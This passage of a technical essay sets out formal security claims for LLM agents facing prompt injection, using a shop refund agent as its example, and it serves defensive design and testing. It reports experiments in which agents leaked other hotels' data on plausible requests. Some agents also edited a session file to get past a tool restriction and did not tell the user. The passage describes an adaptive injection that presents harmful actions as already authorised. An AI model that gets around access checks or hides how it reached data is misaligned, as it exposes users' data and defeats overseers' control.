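Suppose the shop lets a customer's email affect payment only through a quarantined model's answer to whether the customer reports damage. Alpay and Alpay's noninterference with a tolerance $\epsilon$ can express this exception. With $B$ as the protected event, $o$ as the attacker's content, $o_0$ as harmless content and $L(o)$ as the information that $o$ may pass on, the condition is

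$$|P(B \mid o) - P(B \mid o_0)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{whenever } L(o) = L(o_0).$$

If $B$ is a payment and $L(o)$ is whether the email reports damage, two emails that both report a cracked kettle must have almost the same chance of a refund, even if one also orders the agent to pay. A lie about the kettle doesn't violate the condition, because the condition compares it with an honest report of the same damage.

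The shop still has to decide whether $L(o)$ means what the email really says or the answer the model returns. If it means what the email says, a planted instruction that makes the model answer "yes" to an email reporting no damage counts towards $\epsilon$, and somebody has to measure how often this happens. If it means the model's answer, ordinary code that acts only on this answer meets the condition with $\epsilon = 0$, but the shop must assume that the attacker chooses the answer. The second definition gives a weaker guarantee, but the shop can verify it by reading the code.

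Robust declassification is a similar property for secrets. It allows a program to release a secret as long as no untrusted party can influence whether it does. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* illustrates this with two tiny programs.

The first program in that 2023 paper always publishes its secret. The rule allows this because the attacker cannot influence whether that happens. The second publishes the secret only if an untrusted value equals 1, which the rule forbids. A refund agent that read out the delivery address for any order number in an email would also break the rule, because the sender would choose whose address it disclosed.

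*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) points out that robust declassification in its basic form does not accommodate endorsement. Askarov and Myers accommodate it by comparing only attacks that agree on every endorsed value. Suppose a program endorses and publishes the answer to "is the customer's guess below secret number A?" It may not then publish whether the same guess is below secret number B, because it endorsed only the comparison with A, not the guess. If it had endorsed the guess itself, it could publish both answers.

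The shop can likewise endorse either the single answer "reports damage" for one order or the whole email. If it endorses the whole email, it has to list in its claim everything else the email could change.

### Counting the attacker's choices in bits

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure how much untrusted information ends up in a trusted output. They call this contamination and define it as

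$$C = I(U_{\text{in}}, T_{\text{out}} \mid T_{\text{in}}),$$

the number of bits that someone who sees the trusted inputs and outputs learns about the untrusted input. For example, a program takes one trusted and one untrusted bit, both random, and outputs 1 if they differ. Anyone who knows the trusted bit and the output can work out the untrusted bit, so the contamination is one bit.

If the output can take only $k$ values, then

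$$C \le H(T_{\text{out}}) \le \log_2 k,$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the output in bits. An agent with three permitted actions therefore lets through at most 1.58 bits per order, however long or clever the email is. Over 50 orders that makes 79 bits.

A few bits can still do a lot of harm. One yes-or-no answer can settle a $5 refund or a patient's drug dose. If the shop raises its refund cap from $200 to $2,000, the number of bits stays the same, but the possible loss grows tenfold.

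The formula can also give too low a figure, because it depends on how much the untrusted input varies. If an attacker sends the same successful lie every time, the input never varies, so the formula gives zero bits of contamination even though every payment goes through. A security claim should therefore use the maximum over all the ways an attacker might choose inputs, which is also at most $\log_2 k$.

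Clarkson and Schneider's other measure, suppression, is the amount of information lost about the correct output. It suits attacks on availability. If a flood of false claims makes the agent refer every case to a clerk, its output no longer shows who is owed a refund.

### Damage and effort

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines the attack surface as the ways an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. It divides the surface into methods (the functions in the system's code), channels and stored data, and weights each item by the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of using it.

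The totals are used only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program. A large total means that an attacker could probably exploit a system's existing flaws with less effort and do more damage, not that the system has many flaws.

A shop could adapt the ratio to dollars. In a made-up example, a fraudster who spends $8 on postage for an empty box and gets a $200 refund has a ratio of 25. If an email costs one cent to send and gets the same refund, the ratio is 20,000. The shop should list the two ratios separately because the email would account for almost all of a combined total.

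### A hotel number taken out of the model's control

Agents often have several ways to reach the same data, which makes it hard to list every input. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied this in a booking service whose database holds many hotels' records. In their experiment, the agent works for a user whose credential covers three hotels, but the current task concerns only one. They gave the agent one of three set-ups:

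- It names a hotel when it asks for bookings, and the server checks that the user's credential covers that hotel.
- It has the same tool, with a standing instruction never to read another hotel's data.
- Its tool has no hotel parameter, and the server takes the current hotel from a session file.

The experiment had 373 trials with eight model configurations. Some requests were ordinary, and some contained a blatant attack, either a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. Others gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties. Baig and colleagues counted leaks from the server's log and not from what the agents reported. The plausible requests produced these results:

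| Set-up | Trials | Leaks | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel parameter, checked against the credential | 41 | 26 | Through the tool |
| Hotel parameter and an instruction | 33 | 0 | |
| No hotel parameter | 56 | 12 | The agent changed the session the server used |

The mix of models differs between set-ups, so the leak rates aren't directly comparable. With the checked parameter, the outcome depended on the model. Three versions of GPT-5.6 refused in all 15 of their trials, and the other models leaked in all 26 of theirs. Claude Opus 5 leaked in all 18 of its trials, although it had resisted all 26 blatant attacks on the same set-up.

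The instruction worked on Claude, which leaked in none of the 18 trials where it was told not to. The other 15 trials with the instruction used GPT-5.6, which had already refused without it, so they provide little evidence about the instruction's effect.

Removing the parameter worked within the tool itself, which never served another hotel's data. But the session file was an ordinary file, and some agents had a shell. In 11 of 13 trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of 13 with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent edited the file or wrote a new one, got the other hotel's bookings, and didn't tell the user how. Baig and colleagues' first detector looked for an unexpected file path and caught only five of these 12 trials, because in the other seven the agent had edited the original file.

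Claude didn't do this in 15 trials with a shell or in 15 without one. A shell therefore makes the bypass possible, but whether an agent uses it depends on the model.

The live service keeps the list of permitted hotels in a token signed with a key that the agent doesn't have. The service rejected all seven missing or altered credentials that Baig and colleagues tried. A signature stops an agent from editing its own permissions, but not from using somebody else's valid token. Some agents in the experiment picked up a neighbouring trial's session file, and the server logged their calls under that trial. A complete claim would therefore also include where the service stores its tokens and what can read them.

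Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, found the same problem in a coding agent. After every tool named for an effect was removed, the agent could still reach five of ten effects through the shell. Takashita recommends tracing which paths exist in the code instead of banning known names. On a trading application, such a check found all eight holes that Takashita had planted, while the existing list of banned strings found two. Takashita also built the check, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would find holes that other people leave.

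### The goal, the assumptions and the cost

Baig and colleagues' formal goal is that the agent receives data only from hotels that the user's credential covers. All 26 leaks through the tool were consistent with this goal, because the credential covered all three hotels. The agents broke a stricter rule that they stay with the hotel in the current task. The researchers acknowledge this difference, but a tester who checked only the formal goal would have approved the set-up that leaked.

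The paper is more explicit than most about what would invalidate its claim. The claim assumes that all data leaves through the checked path, that the credentials list the right hotels, that nobody changes a connection's permissions while it is open, and that no connection passes from one user to another. The live service applies its filter in application code, and its database account can read every hotel's rows. Any code that opened its own connection would therefore bypass the protection, though an analysis of the server's code found no tool that does.

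Joined tables are also easy to miss. A filter on bookings doesn't restrict the guest records linked to them, and in one such relationship 15.7% of rows linked to another hotel's records.

The protection also slows the service down. Opening a new connection for every request keeps permissions from passing between users, but each connection took 638 milliseconds over the researchers' remote link, about 21 times as long as a typical query. When a user's permissions grew from 10 hotels to 15, the median query time rose from about 1 second to about 10 seconds.

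### What zero successes show

Defences outside the model have mostly been tested against fixed attacks. Such tests made many earlier defences look much stronger than they were. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reported a test of Progent, a defence outside the model, against an adaptive attack. Progent uses ordinary code to check each tool call against written rules, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The attack targets this model by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that the user has already authorised.

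Both the agent and the rule-writing model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers combined the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every attack goal for that setting, and ran the whole test three times:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
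| Attack success: workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but it also made the agent complete far fewer tasks. The adaptive attack is weaker evidence, because on average it did worse than the standard one. The researchers suspect its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted tools, or one optimised with access to the model's internals. LaunchSafe, the company that ran the test, builds its own products on this kind of defence.

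The workspace result shows why a test needs an undefended baseline. In one example, the agent read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Testing Progent only on workspace tasks would have produced a perfect score that was not due to Progent.

Even a zero against a strong attack has limited meaning. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate 95% upper bound on $p$:

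$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero successes in 100 attempts is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. For the 33 trials in which an instruction kept agents to one hotel, the upper bound is 9%. Baig and colleagues get 10% from a slightly different formula, and note that passing $n$ trials limits the likely success rate but doesn't show that an attack can't succeed.

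The bound assumes that attempts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution of attacks, but adaptive attackers don't behave that way. Suppose one email in a million always gets a refund. A random sample of 1,000 emails will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. So no number of failed attempts can establish invariance. Repeating the same attacks adds little evidence, and three nearly identical runs of the Progent test don't triple the number of independent trials.

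Alpay and Alpay therefore record whether the attacker's text still reaches the model, as well as whether the attack succeeds. They compared six set-ups in 576 runs on two very small models, and half of the runs were attacks. When delimiters marked the untrusted text, the attacker's text still reached the model every time, and 43.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 37.5% with no defence. A combination of filters removed the attacker's text in every case, and none of the 48 attacks against it succeeded.

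The second result is more convincing than a zero with no explanation because a tester can check its explanation without running the model. But the test looked only for exact strings, so it would have missed a paraphrased secret.

They also give a bound for a system that first removes forbidden text and then checks the proposed action:

$$R \le r\,\big(q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,\delta\big).$$

Here $R$ is the chance that a forbidden action goes ahead, and $q$ is the chance that the forbidden text gets through. The model proposes the action with probability $p_{\text{open}}$ if the text gets through, and with probability at most $\delta$ if it doesn't. The final check misses a forbidden proposal with probability at most $r$. An average miss rate from ordinary tests is not a safe value for $r$, because an attacker may find proposals that the check always misses.

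### The refund claim, completed

The shop can now write its own claim. All the numbers here are invented. For each order, the agent has three permitted actions: pay a refund, refuse it, or pass the case to a clerk. Ordinary code chooses between them from the returns record and the quarantined model's answer about damage. A separate payment service enforces these limits:

- A refund goes only to the card that paid for the order.
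- It can't exceed the order's price or $200, whichever is lower.
- Each order gets at most one refund, including refunds that clerks make by phone.
- The agent can pay refunds on at most 50 orders a week, across all customers.

| Input | Who can influence it | Route | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about damage | A customer | Lies or plants an instruction in an email | Almost nothing |
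| Returns record | A customer | Posts an empty box | $8 |
| Returns record | A thief | Enters a return with a stolen warehouse password | The effort of stealing it |
| Order price and card | A customer | Places an order | The price of the goods, paid in advance |
| Payment limits | An administrator | Changes the settings | Outside the claim |

If an attacker wins every case, the agent pays out at most

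$$50 \times \$200 = \$10{,}000 \text{ a week}.$$

The limit depends on the payment service and the order data it uses, not on the email, the model's answer or the returns record, because the calculation already assumes the worst about those three. If the shop allowed 50 orders per customer account instead, an attacker could raise the limit by opening more accounts.

The vague version of the claim was that the agent is secure against prompt injection because it relies on trusted records. The finished version could read:

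> Whatever anyone writes in an email or enters in the returns record, the agent pays at most $200 per order and $10,000 a week, and only to the card that paid for the order. Within these limits, customers can still get refunds they aren't owed by lying about damage or returning an empty box. They can also use up the week's 50 payments, after which honest customers have to wait for a clerk. These limits are not guaranteed if an attacker controls the payment service, the order system or an administrator's account, or if the agent has any other way to send money.

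A tester can check the limits without having to write an email that fools the models. They replace the models with a program that always returns the result an attacker would want, submit more than 50 claims from several accounts, include some orders above $200, and add up the money that leaves the shop's bank account. They also look for any file, shell or key that would let the agent pay by another route.

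The shop can use test emails to estimate separately how much it is likely to lose below the limit. If $10,000 a week is too much to risk, it can lower the cap to $50 and send claims for more expensive goods to clerks. That cuts the limit to $2,500 a week but gives the clerks more work and makes more customers wait.
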